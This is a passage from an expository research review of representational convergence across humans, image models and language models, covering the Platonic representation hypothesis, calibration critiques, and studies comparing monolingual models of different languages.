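The names increased agreement in both experiments, although they added no information about how the shapes looked. They seem to have sharpened the categories: people who had heard names placed shapes of the same kind closer together relative to shapes of the other kind. This effect accounted for all of the increased agreement in the first experiment and most of it in the second. Suffill and colleagues warn that they did not compare names with other kinds of marker, so a colored border might work just as well.

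Pairs of students who spoke the same language and saw the same shapes had an average correlation of only 0.12 without names. The materials are too different for a direct comparison, but the correlation of 0.09 between languages in the 81-language study does not have to mean that their speakers organize the world very differently.

Everyone in the named groups learned the same two words, so the experiments show how a shared vocabulary can make people's concepts more alike. They don't test whether different vocabularies make concepts less alike. Suffill and colleagues cite a study of ten-month-old infants that comes closer to testing that. Infants who heard two names for a continuous series of objects divided it into two categories, while infants who heard one name treated it as a single category.

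## Image models and language models compared: the Platonic representation hypothesis

Nearly all the learners compared so far either spoke a language or had learned from text. Some image models learn only from pictures, without captions. If such a model and a language model trained only on text represent the same things as similar, a shared vocabulary cannot fully explain the agreement.

Huh and colleagues made this comparison to support the Platonic representation hypothesis, their claim that neural networks come to represent the world in similar ways as they grow. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. On this view, images and text are like those shadows, and capable networks infer the world that produced them.

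### Pictures and their captions

Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models on the same 1,000 photographs of places. They measured the agreement between two models by mutual nearest neighbors, the average share of a photograph's 10 nearest neighbors that the models have in common. They also tested each model on 19 classification tasks and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best performance. Models that solved many tasks agreed closely with one another, while models that solved few varied more.

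The sample was less diverse than its size suggests. Forty-nine of the models had the same small design and training method and differed only in their training images, some of which were synthetic. A model trained on artificial patterns will probably do badly on photographs and also differ from other models. Part of the trend may therefore reflect which models were trained on realistic images.

An image model and a language model cannot process the same input, so Huh and colleagues gave the image model 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language model their captions. The score measured how often a picture and its caption had the same neighbors. The researchers did not know which layers would agree, so they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest average score.

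Language models that predicted text better also matched the image models more closely, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better image models also matched the language models more closely. CLIP, an OpenAI image model trained on captioned pictures, matched them most closely, as one would expect, but the trend also held for image models trained without captions.

However, the highest score was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, so even the best pairs of models shared fewer than two of every ten neighbors. The shuffled baseline was much lower, at about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a sign of major differences.

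### Why larger models might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. The first is that general-purpose models perform many tasks. A network that only has to tell day from night can rely on brightness, but one that also has to recognize faces and read signs needs to represent much more. Each added task leaves fewer representations that work for all of them. Huh and colleagues accept that this argument does not apply to specialized models, since a system that predicts protein structures may have little in common with one that keeps a car in its lane. Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis restricted their claim in the same way when critics raised the pixel game. Since people choose the tasks, a representation that works for all of them may reflect human purposes more than it reflects the world.

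Larger models should also have more similar representations. If there is one best representation for a given objective, a small network may be unable to express it, and two small networks may learn different approximations. Large networks are more likely to be able to express it, and so to learn the same one. This argument applies to models with different objectives only if their best representations are nearly the same.

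A very large network could also fit its data in many complicated ways. Huh and colleagues argue that neural networks tend to find simple solutions, and that this tendency grows with size, so large networks should avoid most of the complicated ones. But a solution that is simple for one kind of network may be complicated for a brain or another kind of network, so this argument explains agreement at least as much by the similarity of the learners as by the structure of the world.

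### A world in which convergence is certain

Huh and colleagues also prove that some learners must converge in an idealized world. This world is a sequence of separate events, which learners encounter only through observations such as pictures or sentences. Every event has exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share either.

The learner receives pairs of observations. Some pairs come from events that happened close together, others are random combinations, and the learner has to tell them apart. Let P(a, b) be the probability that a nearby pair consists of a and b, and let P(a) and P(b) be the probabilities of each observation by itself. A random pair consists of a and b with probability P(a) · P(b). The best judgment depends on the ratio of these probabilities, whose logarithm is the *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI:

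PMI(a, b) = log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

PMI is 0 if a and b occur together as often as they would by chance, 1 if they occur together twice as often as that, and −1 if half as often.

The learner gives each observation a vector and scores a pair of observations by the inner product of their vectors, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. Training moves this inner product toward the PMI plus a constant. If each event recurs near itself often enough, the inner product can reach that value exactly. After enough training, the learner's similarity structure is therefore the table of PMI values for its observations. Since pictures and sentences each correspond one-to-one with events, two pictures or two sentences occur together exactly as often as the events they represent. So a picture learner and a sentence learner both end up with the PMI table of the events, apart from the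 constant.

The proof fails if one language merges events that another separates. For example, suppose a world has four events: an object goes into a container tightly, an object goes in loosely, someone tugs an object out, and someone tips an object out. For every two different events, the table shows how many of every 64 nearby pairs combine them.

| | Tight placement | Loose placement | Tugging out | Tipping out |
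|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight placement | 8 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Loose placement | 1 | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Tugging out | 6 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Tipping out | 1 | 6 | 1 | 8 |

One learner reads Korean text that uses *kkita* for tight placement and *nehta* for loose placement. The other reads English text that uses "in" for both. Both languages have separate words for tugging and tipping.

Each event makes up a quarter of the total, so each combination would occur 4 times by chance. *Kkita* occurs near the word for tugging 6 times, which gives a PMI of log₂(6/4), or 0.58, and near the word for tipping once, which gives log₂(1/4), or −2. "In" makes up half of the English observations, so it would occur 8 times by chance with each way of taking things out. It occurs 7 times with each, which gives log₂(7/8), or −0.19.

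| Word | PMI with tugging out | PMI with tipping out |
|---|---|---|
| Korean *kkita* | 0.58 | −2 |
| Korean *nehta* | −2 | 0.58 |
| English "in" | −0.19 | −0.19 |

The Korean learner recovers the structure of the events. The English learner has one concept that is equally related to tugging and tipping. Both have learned their text perfectly, so neither more data nor a larger network would make them agree. The Korean words carry 2 bits of information about which event happened, and the English words carry 1.5.

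Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real images and texts do not match one-to-one. No picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and no description fully conveys a total solar eclipse. They suggest that two representations can align only as far as their inputs share information. Consistent with this, they found that image and language models agreed more when the captions were longer and more detailed. Real English also loses less than the example suggests, because a writer can mention the cork or say that someone squeezed it in.

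A deeper limitation is that the proof takes the division of the world into events as given. If two learners divided the same afternoon into different events, their tables would have different rows, and the proof would not apply. The proof shows that learners with the same categories will arrange them the same way, but universalists and relativists disagree about whether learners have the same categories to begin with.

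*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds to inferring a single underlying reality from observed convergence. It suggests, more modestly, that models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. If those observations are photographs people took and captions they wrote, that structure includes human habits.

### Correcting the scores for network size

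The baseline of 0.01 applies to a single pair of layers, but Huh and colleagues kept the highest-scoring of many pairs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can score higher for reasons unrelated to real similarity.

One reason is that deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare. Two networks with 10 layers each have 100 pairs, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 100.

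Another is width, the length of a network's vectors. With thousands of entries per vector and only about 1,000 items, unrelated items tend to be nearly the same distance apart. Each network's table of similarities then has large values where an item is compared with itself and fairly uniform values everywhere else. Two such tables look alike even if the networks have nothing in common, so CKA gives them a high score. The mutual nearest-neighbor score is barely affected, because its chance level depends on the number of neighbors and items, not on width.

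Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by *null calibration*. They scramble the pairing between pictures and captions, recompute the score for every pair of layers, and keep the highest, just as in the real comparison. After many repetitions, they take as the threshold τ the value that only about 5% of the scrambled results exceed. The calibrated score is (s − τ) / (1 − τ), where s is the observed score, or 0 if s is below the threshold. An invented example shows how this can remove a trend:

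| Language model | Observed CKA | Threshold | Calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Large | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.17 |

The larger model seems to agree better with the image model, but the whole increase comes from its size.

Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 204 pairs of image and language models, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia pictures. The correlation between a language model's CKA score and its rank in language skill was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For the nearest-neighbor score, it stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly matched on which items were neighbors, but not on how far apart those neighbors were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighborhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, which implies the Aristotelian one.

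Some researchers think this concedes too much. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out that the nearest-neighbor score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and uses them. To separate these two differences, they connected all of a model's items into a tree with the shortest possible total length, and counted the links that two models' trees shared. This overlap generally rose with model size even after calibration, but it weakened when they also required the shared links to have similar lengths. They concluded that models converge on which items are related across the whole collection, but much less on distances.

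However, such a tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbor. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) found that these links make up about 88% of the links shared by the trees of image and language models. The tree measure therefore mostly measures neighborhoods again, and gives only weak evidence of agreement beyond them. *From Plato to Aristotle* still leaves global convergence an open question, because the calibrated CKA trend kept its direction at the middle and last layers when the data were prepared as Huh and colleagues had done.

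### From a thousand pictures to 15 million

The local agreement remains after calibration, but "local" is a looser standard in a small collection than in a large one. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbors are the closest 1%. A picture of a car may have a bus and a motorcycle among its neighbors because the collection contains no other cars.

Suppose a collection has 1,100 pictures, 11 of each of 100 kinds of thing. An image model and a language model both keep the kinds apart, but order the members of each kind in unrelated ways. With k = 10, each picture's neighbors in both models are the other ten of its kind, so the score is 1. If the collection grows to 11 million pictures, with 110,000 of each kind, the ten nearest neighbors are only a small part of that kind, and the score for the same two models falls to about 0.0001. It returns to 1 if k also grows to cover the whole kind.

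*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) used this test to compare DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, with the language model OpenLLaMA. It enlarged the *gallery*, the collection searched for neighbors.

| Gallery | Score with 10 neighbors | Score with 1 neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 Wikipedia pictures | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million web pictures | 0.008 | 0.001 |

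When Koepke and colleagues instead set k to 1% of the gallery, the score stayed stable. In a gallery of one million, better language models no longer agreed more with the image model at k = 10, but they still did at 1%. The researchers concluded that image and language models share coarse structure but organize the details differently. In their illustration, an image model places a car near other cars in the same pose, while a language model places it near cars of the same make.

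A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance for a gallery that large. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so beating chance is not enough to show convergence. Even the coarse agreement is modest, since a stable score at 1% means that the two models share only about one in seven of their closest items.

The larger gallery also included web captions, which often describe pictures poorly. Koepke and colleagues checked whether the drop was an artifact by comparing models of the same type, and those pairs kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. But this check does not rule out bad captions as a cause of the drop, because two language models given the same caption can represent it similarly even if it has little to do with the picture.

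Their experiment on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, deals with this objection better. They had Google's Gemini write captions of up to 500 words for the photographs and compared the models by representational similarity analysis. Agreement between image and language models rose as captions grew to between 100 and 250 words, then levelled off at 51% to 58% of the agreement between image models. By CKA, which depends mostly on the broadest differences between items, the figure was 83% to 92%.

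When image and language models ordered photographs within a single category, their agreement reached 77% to 85% of the level between image models, a higher share than when they ordered all photographs. Much of the gap must therefore come from how the models relate photographs across categories, so the results do not divide neatly into coarse agreement and fine disagreement.

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) report in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that no linear transformation aligns existing image and language representations. They attribute the mismatch to the data, so they expect it to persist at any scale. Huh and colleagues had cited evidence that a single linear transformation can connect an image model to a language model that then writes good captions. The two findings are compatible if good captions require only the coarse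 structure of the representations to match.

### Better captions and newer models

Huh and colleagues predicted that language models would agree more and more with image models as they improved. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, many of them newer, on the original 1,024 pictures. The agreement leveled off among the models that did best on tests of reasoning and knowledge. The earlier trend predicted their agreement scores worse than guessing the average would have. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to ordinary text prediction.

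Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, offer the best defense of the prediction. They measured how closely 21 language models agreed with an image model on several sets of captioned pictures, and correlated this agreement with the language models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.46 on the Wikipedia pictures, whose captions are short and noisy, and 0.66 on DOCCI, a set with detailed captions written by people. When they shortened the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length, it was still 0.59. They concluded that captions need to be clean and informative, but not necessarily long. Agreement was unrelated to performance on arithmetic problems, which is reasonable if agreement reflects knowledge about the visible world. However, Huh and colleagues had reported that language models closer to image models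 were also better at arithmetic problems.

Better captions also raised the agreement itself. On DOCCI and another dataset with captions written by people, the score exceeded 0.3, about twice the maximum that Huh and colleagues found. That was higher than the agreement between the image and text parts of CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. Poor captions therefore caused some of the gap between 0.16 and 1. Herbst and colleagues nonetheless found that pairs of models of the same type scored about 0.5, well above their pairs of image and language models.

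These experiments used galleries of 1,024 pictures and k = 10, so they do not answer the objection about gallery size. Herbst and colleagues show that better language models agree more with image models about the closest 1% of the gallery, as Koepke and colleagues also found. It is still unknown whether this holds for finer distinctions with captions as good as DOCCI's. Koepke and colleagues' results with long ImageNet captions suggest that richer descriptions help only up to a point, but a language model wrote those captions and may have omitted details that a person would mention.

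### Networks that have learned nothing

Both studies use the agreement between two models of the same type as the benchmark for image-language agreement. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, give a reason to doubt that benchmark. They compared the representations of 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems, then did the same with untrained versions of the models, whose parameters were random.

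| | Untrained networks | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Nearest-neighbor overlap (k = 5) | 0.592 | 0.435 |

The untrained networks agreed more than the trained ones. Usama and Chang concluded that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared architecture, and that training makes models less alike.

The CKA figures are hard to interpret because Usama and Chang did not calibrate them. Most of the networks have vectors with thousands of entries, but the study used only 800 problems, so vector length alone could produce high scores. Consistent with this, the same trained models scored 0.83 to 0.90 on subsets of about 200 problems and 0.612 on all 800, though other differences between the comparisons may also have contributed.

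The nearest-neighbor result is harder to dismiss, since width barely affects that measure and chance would give less than 0.01. It probably arises because a random network still preserves information about its input. Two problems with similar wording produce similar vectors in any such network, so different untrained networks produce the same neighbors. If so, a shuffled baseline is too lenient for two models that read the same text, because shuffling also removes the agreement that comes from the input.

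This weakens the comparison between models of the same type, because some of their score of 0.5 may come from sharing an input. It doesn't undermine the comparison between image models and language models in the same way. Pixels and words have no surface similarity, so two untrained networks, one given pictures and the other captions, have no obvious way to agree. Defenders of the Platonic hypothesis can therefore argue that the gap between 0.3 and 0.5 exaggerates how much image and language models differ in what they have learned.

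Usama and Chang also found that trained models' representations were much more similar in the layers before the answer formed (CKA of 0.875) than in those after it (0.274). Even language models that represent the input similarly can therefore differ in how they use it.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that models may converge on human-like representations because of how people build them, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They call this "sociological bias". The image and language models in these experiments are mostly transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, so their agreement is weaker evidence about the world than agreement between very different learners would be.

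Overlapping training data could also explain the agreement between image and language models. An image model trained without captions still learns from photographs that people chose to take and share, and people write most about the things they photograph. Koepke and colleagues think broad agreement on categories is to be expected from overlapping internet data. The experiments cannot distinguish this explanation from the Platonic one, because all the models learned from records that people made.

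### Agreement and category boundaries

Two models could agree completely on how similar things are and still have different categories, because similarity scores don't include category boundaries. For example, two learners could place a cup, a mug and a bowl at the same distances from one another, yet one could group the mug with the cup and the other could group it with the bowl. Similarly, GPT-4 reproduced the color wheel but misplaced the border between the two Russian categories of blue.

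An image model that arranges cars by pose and a language model that arranges them by make can both keep cars separate from bicycles, so low agreement on fine detail does not show that their categories differ, either. The drop from 0.135 to 0.008 is therefore weak evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. It is better evidence against a strong reading of the Platonic hypothesis, which predicts the same similarity structure at every level of detail.

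Coarse agreement also has little bearing on the differences between languages that interest relativists. A coarse comparison groups tight fits with loose ones and light blues with dark ones. A thousand Wikipedia pictures probably include few corks in bottles or rings on poles, so ignoring tightness of fit would barely lower a model's average score.

Agreement between image and language models also varies from item to item, which the average does not show. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) measured how much four image models differed in where they placed each of the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures. For the pictures on which the image models agreed most, agreement with language models was up to twice as high as for the others. Hosseini and colleagues did not establish what those pictures have in common. If they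 mostly show typical examples of familiar things, models would agree least on items near the edges of categories.

A better test of boundaries would use a graded series, such as photographs of vessels that change step by step from a cup to a bowl, each with a caption that gives the vessel's measurements but not its name. Researchers could train a simple classifier for each model on clear cups and bowls, then check whether the image model and the language model switch from cup to bowl at the same step. The test would still rely on two categories chosen by the researchers.

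## Models trained separately on different languages: testing the shared-data confound

Image models and language models may agree because they learned from records of the same human activity. This concern is stronger when researchers compare language models with one another, because two models trained on many of the same web pages may agree for that reason alone. Public web pages are a major source of training text for all leading commercial models, but few developers publish that text, so outsiders cannot measure how much of it two models share.

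Overlap is only part of this shared-data confound, because English can also influence what a model learns about other languages. Developers have far more text in some languages than in others. *Goldfish* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for two multilingual models from 2022. XGLM learned from 71 gigabytes of Norwegian, which has 5.4 million native speakers, but only 0.01 gigabytes of Quechua, which has 7.3 million. BLOOM's 1.61 terabytes of text included 0.07 megabytes of Akan, a West African language with 8.1 million native speakers. BLOOM can hardly have learned from so little text how Akan speakers categorize things, so it probably relies on better-represented languages instead.

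Documents that contain two languages give a model another way to connect them. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) cites a finding that about 2% of documents were bilingual in web mixtures of 240 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Translated text can also connect languages. When GPT-4o answered in Hausa, it followed the English convention for "in front", and Lee and colleagues suspected that machine-translated English captions were the reason.

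Researchers can remove much of the confound by comparing models trained separately, each on text in a different language. These models share no documents or parameters. Their training data could still include translations of the same documents, and the models usually have similar designs.

### Nine languages, nine models

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compares models from Goldfish, a collection of small single-language models that Chang and colleagues trained. It uses the models for English, French, German, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, which form 36 pairs. Each model has 125 million parameters and its own vocabulary, and was trained on text in its own language equivalent to one gigabyte of English.

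A corpus that is supposed to be German may contain some English. To check, Zhou and colleagues sampled 5,000 lines from each corpus and ran a language identification program on them. In the other eight corpora, it labeled at most 0.1% of the lines as English with high confidence: five lines in Hindi, four in French and at most one in each of the rest. At that rate, a model would have seen about one megabyte of English. For comparison, the smallest Goldfish models learned from five megabytes of their own language.

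The audit makes stray English an unlikely explanation, but it could not detect German text translated from English. Some Goldfish corpora contain translations of a common source, the Bible. Chang and colleagues dropped languages whose only available text was the Bible, but kept the Bible in corpora that also had other text.

Zhou and colleagues then gave the models sentences that were translations of one another. They turned each sentence into one vector by averaging the vectors of its words, giving more weight to later words because the model has read more of the sentence by then. At the last layer, the average CKA over the 36 language pairs was 0.78, compared with 0.17 when they shuffled the sentences so that translations were no longer matched. Rescaling the score against this baseline, much as Gröger and colleagues do, would lower it only to about 0.73. Some values differ between the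 paper's tables (English and French score 0.81 in one and 0.86 in another), but the shuffled scores are far lower in all of them.

Scrambling removes other similarities along with the match in meaning. A translation usually keeps the original's length, its numbers and many of its names, and these could make two models' vectors more alike even if the models captured little of the meaning. These similarities are unlikely to explain most of the agreement, because the agreement rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes while the test sentences stayed the same.

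Representations of individual words were much less similar across languages than those of whole sentences. When Zhou and colleagues matched each word with its counterpart in the translation, the average CKA was 0.38, compared with 0.03 for scrambled sentences. This matters for the debate about concepts because a sentence about an election can resemble its translation even if the two languages' words for "party" or "vote" have somewhat different associations.

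The models also agreed more when their languages were alike. The English and German models scored 0.82 with each other, while the Chinese model scored 0.64 with the Arabic model and 0.65 with the Hindi model. The best predictor of CKA was *syntactic distance*, a measure of how much two languages differ in grammar, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Geographic distance had a correlation of −0.44, and differences in the languages' sounds had no significant correlation. Pairs of models that predicted their own languages better also agreed more, as the Platonic representation hypothesis implies.

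A moderate relativist would expect the link to grammar, but these measures of distance are correlated with one another, so the link may partly reflect something other than grammar. Related European languages also share much history and subject matter, and probably more translated text.

All nine models had the same design, so Zhou and colleagues compared five larger models that different groups had built for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. The average CKA was 0.71, compared with 0.18 for the scrambled baseline. This makes agreement between languages less likely to be a quirk of Goldfish, but all five models are transformers, and their shared architecture could still be part of the cause. Zhou and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they describe the models as sharing nothing except the goal of modeling text.

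### Rotating one model's vectors onto another's

CKA does not show which vector in one model corresponds to which in the other. For this, Zhou and colleagues used *Procrustes alignment*, which finds the rotation (or reflection) that brings one set of points as close as possible to another. A rotation changes the points' coordinates but not the distances and angles between them.

In an invented example, the English and German models each represent a sentence as a vector of two numbers. Someone compares the models on two sentences and finds that rotating the English vectors by a quarter turn gives exactly the German ones. They then test the same rotation on a new sentence.

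| Sentence | English model | After a quarter turn | German model |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| The shop is closed | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| The dog is asleep (new) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−0.9, 1.2) |

The prediction for the new sentence is slightly off, but the German position nearest to it is still the right one. If the models had arranged the three sentences in quite different shapes, no rotation would have aligned them.

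Real vectors are longer (768 numbers in Goldfish) and never match exactly, so the method finds the matrix W that minimizes the total squared error, ‖XW − Y‖². Each row of X is an English sentence's vector, and the same row of Y is the vector of its translation. The constraint WᵀW = I restricts W to rotations and reflections. The exact solution is W = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY.

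Zhou and colleagues fitted a rotation for each pair of languages on about 4,000 translated sentences and tested it on about 1,000 others. After rotation, the nearest vector in the other language belonged to the correct translation 89% of the time, compared with 0.2% without rotation. More flexible mappings, which could also stretch the space, came closer to the target vectors on average but found the right translation less often (81%).

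Finding one sentence among 1,000 is a fairly coarse test, since most of the others are about something else. The rotation also left large errors. For English paired with French, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, the total error at a middle layer was 79% to 93% of the size of the target vectors, where guessing zero every time would give 100%. Zhou and colleagues found that most of this error lay in directions along which the target vectors vary little, which explains why retrieval works so well. They argued that the error has little effect on the model. The remaining differences could still be important, because a rarely used direction could encode a distinction such as tight or loose fit, which affects few sentences.

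### Moving a country from one model to another

Zhou and colleagues also used activation patching, with 30 countries and their capitals, to test whether a model can use a rotated vector from another model. For example, they give the English model "The capital of Japan is" and record its internal state at "Japan". They then give the German model the German for "The capital of France is" and replace its state at "France" with the rotated English state for "Japan". They do this at every layer from a chosen starting point to the last. If the rotation preserves the country's identity, the German model should become more likely to answer Tokyo.

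The 30 countries form 870 ordered pairs of different source and target countries. Inserting rotated English states into the German model raised the probability of the source country's capital in 85% of pairs, and the rate ranged from 66% to 85% across the five target languages. States from the target model itself, which need no rotation, raised it in 76% to 98% of pairs. Random vectors with the same overall statistics raised it in about 50%, and English states without rotation did so in fewer.

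This is better evidence than similarity scores that the models represent countries in corresponding ways, but it is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Zhou and colleagues say that patching "flips" the prediction, but they measured only whether the capital's probability increased. If Tokyo's probability rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, that would count as a success even if the German model still answered "Paris". The researchers also chose the starting layer separately for each language to get the clearest result. With one fixed starting layer, the German figure was 80%.

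Other facts transferred less reliably from English to German. For the continent of a country, the rotated state raised the right answer 53% of the time, compared with 88% for the German model's own states and 5% for random vectors. For the author of a literary work, the corresponding figures were 47%, 55% and 17%. The random-vector baseline evidently varies with the question, so chance is not 50% for every question.

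Capitals are also a favorable case for universalism. Governments designate them, encyclopedias everywhere list them, and their names are similar in many languages.

Zhou and colleagues also note that most of their languages are widely used and more than half are Indo-European. They tested English against Tagalog, Swahili, Uzbek and Amharic and found similar gaps between matched and scrambled sentences, but did not try rotation or patching with these four languages. The training text for these languages also contained more foreign material (1.5% of the Swahili lines were English). They stopped at models of about a billion parameters because most larger models described as monolingual were also trained on other languages.

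### Whether translated test sentences favor agreement

The main set of test sentences, FLORES-200, comes from Wikipedia, news and travel guides. *BOUQuET* (Andrews, Artetxe and colleagues, 2025) describes it as centered on English. If its sentences reflect what English writers choose to mention, so will every translation, and the models may look more alike than they would on text originally written in each language.

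BOUQuET allows a partial check because proficient speakers wrote its sentences in French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Mandarin, Russian and Spanish, and supplied the English versions. (*Omnilingual MT* (2026) counts eight original languages other than English.) The sentences cover fiction, conversations, social media and instructions as well as more formal writing. Zhou and colleagues found almost the same gap between matched and scrambled sentences on BOUQuET (0.58) as on FLORES (0.61), so writing the sentences in English first does not seem to cause the agreement.

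The average score hides a large drop for pairs that include Arabic. With plain averaging of word vectors, these pairs scored 0.73 to 0.80 on FLORES but only 0.54 to 0.60 on BOUQuET. Arabic was not among the original seven languages, so the quality or style of the translation may be responsible. *Omnilingual MT* reports that translation companies relying only on English delivered poorer work.

BOUQuET doesn't remove a more basic bias, because its sentences are still translations, and translators try to preserve the original meaning. Someone translating "She pushed the cork into the bottle" into Korean would choose *kkita* because the English sentence already describes a tight fit. Both models then receive a description of the same event, so the test shows whether they represent it similarly, but not whether a Korean speaker who saw the scene would have mentioned the same things. To test that,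 people would have to describe the same pictures or films independently in their own languages, and researchers would then compare the models on those descriptions.

### What a second language does to English concepts

Zhou and colleagues compared models of different languages, while Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether learning another language alongside English changes how a model represents English concepts. They trained 40 models with the same design and vocabulary, each with 310 million parameters. Some learned only English, and the others learned English plus one other language: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German. The training text came from a collection designed to resemble the language children encounter, including conversations, children's books and subtitles.

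For each pair of models, the researchers fitted a Procrustes rotation on 3,000 common English words, then compared the models on 1,000 other English concepts. They measured where each concept fell along 50 contrasts, such as red and white, or individualism and collectivism. For example, a model that has learned Chinese might place "wedding dress" closer to red than an English-only model would.

The calculation uses the direction from one end of a contrast to the other, such as from red to white. Suppose "wedding dress" is at 5 along that direction in an English-only model and at 2.6 in a bilingual one, a disagreement of 2.4. Two English-only models that start from different random numbers also disagree, say by 2.2 on average, so the second language accounts for at most an extra 0.2. Mukherjee and colleagues averaged the disagreement over all concepts and contrasts and subtracted the average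 for English-only pairs.

They ran four versions of the comparison, because a bilingual model differs from an English-only one in both the amount of English in its training data and the length of its training. The table gives the median extra disagreement across the eight added languages. Each training step covers about 33,000 tokens.

| What is equal | English steps (English-only / bilingual) | Total steps (English-only / bilingual) | English documents | Median extra disagreement |
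|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | 1,500 / 1,500 | 1,500 / 3,000 | Same | 0.16 |
| Amount of English | 1,500 / 1,500 | 1,500 / 3,000 | Different | 0.18 |
| Total training | 3,000 / 1,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 | Same | 0.53 |
| Total training | 3,000 / 1,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 | Different | 0.32 |

All four medians were above zero, and on average the difference was largest in the middle layers. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that the added language can change how a model represents English concepts.

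The effect of adding a second language is small compared with the ordinary variation between English-only models. Two English-only models differed by 2.26 on average after 1,500 steps and by 3.20 after 3,000, and the second language increased this difference by roughly 7% to 17%. The change in nearest neighbors was even smaller. Two English-only models differed on about 77% of a concept's 25 nearest neighbors, compared with about 79% for an English-only and a bilingual model. The researchers trained only one model for each bilingual condition. The eight comparisons within a row also appear to use the same English-only model, so if that model was unusual, all eight differences would be too high.

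The four versions also don't separate the effect of training length from that of the amount of English. When the amount of English is equal, the bilingual model has trained for twice as long, and when total training is equal, it has trained on half as much English. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that neither factor alone can explain the difference, since it remains when either is matched. But extra training could produce the difference in the first two rows, and having less English could produce it in the other two. Comparing English-only models trained for 1,500 and 3,000 steps would show how much training length matters by itself.

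The control words make a cultural interpretation less likely. Mukherjee and colleagues included 100 common physical terms, such as parts of the body, whose meanings they expected to vary less between cultures. The extra disagreement for these terms averaged 0.48, compared with 0.39 for the main concepts, which covered areas such as food, religion and family. If the extra disagreement mainly reflected cultural associations, it should have been smaller for the physical terms. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the effect as a general change in representation and suggest that meanings may be competing for the same parameters. The contrasts may also suit the physical terms poorly, since a word like "knee" has no clear place between individualism and collectivism.

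Some concepts moved toward opposite ends of a contrast depending on the added language, as a relativist would predict. Mukherjee and colleagues give twelve examples, but without repeated runs for each language, some of these movements could be due to chance.

### How both results can be true

Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the added language should hardly matter, while Mukherjee and colleagues' results suggest that it does. But the two experiments measure differences of very different sizes. CKA and sentence retrieval depend mostly on large differences, such as the one between a sentence about a volcano and one about an election. A model's association for "wedding dress" could move partway from white toward red with little effect on either measure.

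The experiments also use different reference points. Zhou and colleagues measured how far the agreement between two models exceeds the shuffled baseline, while Mukherjee and colleagues measured how far it falls short of the agreement between two English-only models, a demanding standard. A score can be well above the first level and still below the second. Even Zhou's models are far from identical, with an average score of 0.38 for individual words.

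These results narrow the shared-data confound, because models can reach broad agreement without reading the same documents. Finer details may still depend on the mixture of languages in the training text. If so, two commercial models trained on similar, mostly English mixtures could share details that models trained on other mixtures would lack, and we could infer little about the world from their agreement on those details. The evidence that the mixture matters is weaker, because the differences were small and the experiment used small models.

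### A theory with shared meanings and separate surfaces

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (October 2026) offer an explanation of why models trained on different languages learn similar representations in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*. They assume that text has a hidden hierarchy, with abstract content at the top and words at the bottom, and that languages share the upper levels but not the lower ones.

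One study tests this with simple invented languages. A program starts with one symbol and replaces it with two others, then replaces each of those with two more. After four rounds, there are 16 symbols, which are the words of a sentence. Each symbol has several possible replacement pairs, and the program chooses one at random. Two languages use the same symbols and rules in the early rounds and different ones in the later rounds. To make a pair of translated sentences, the program runs the early rounds once, then finishes the sentence separately in each language.

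The best way to predict the next word in such a language is an algorithm called *belief propagation*. It uses the words so far to calculate the probabilities of the hidden symbols just above them, then uses those to calculate the probabilities of the symbols higher up. It then works back down from the top to the next word. If each layer of a network performs one step, the early and late layers handle one language's own rules, and the middle layers also contain the abstract symbols that translations share.

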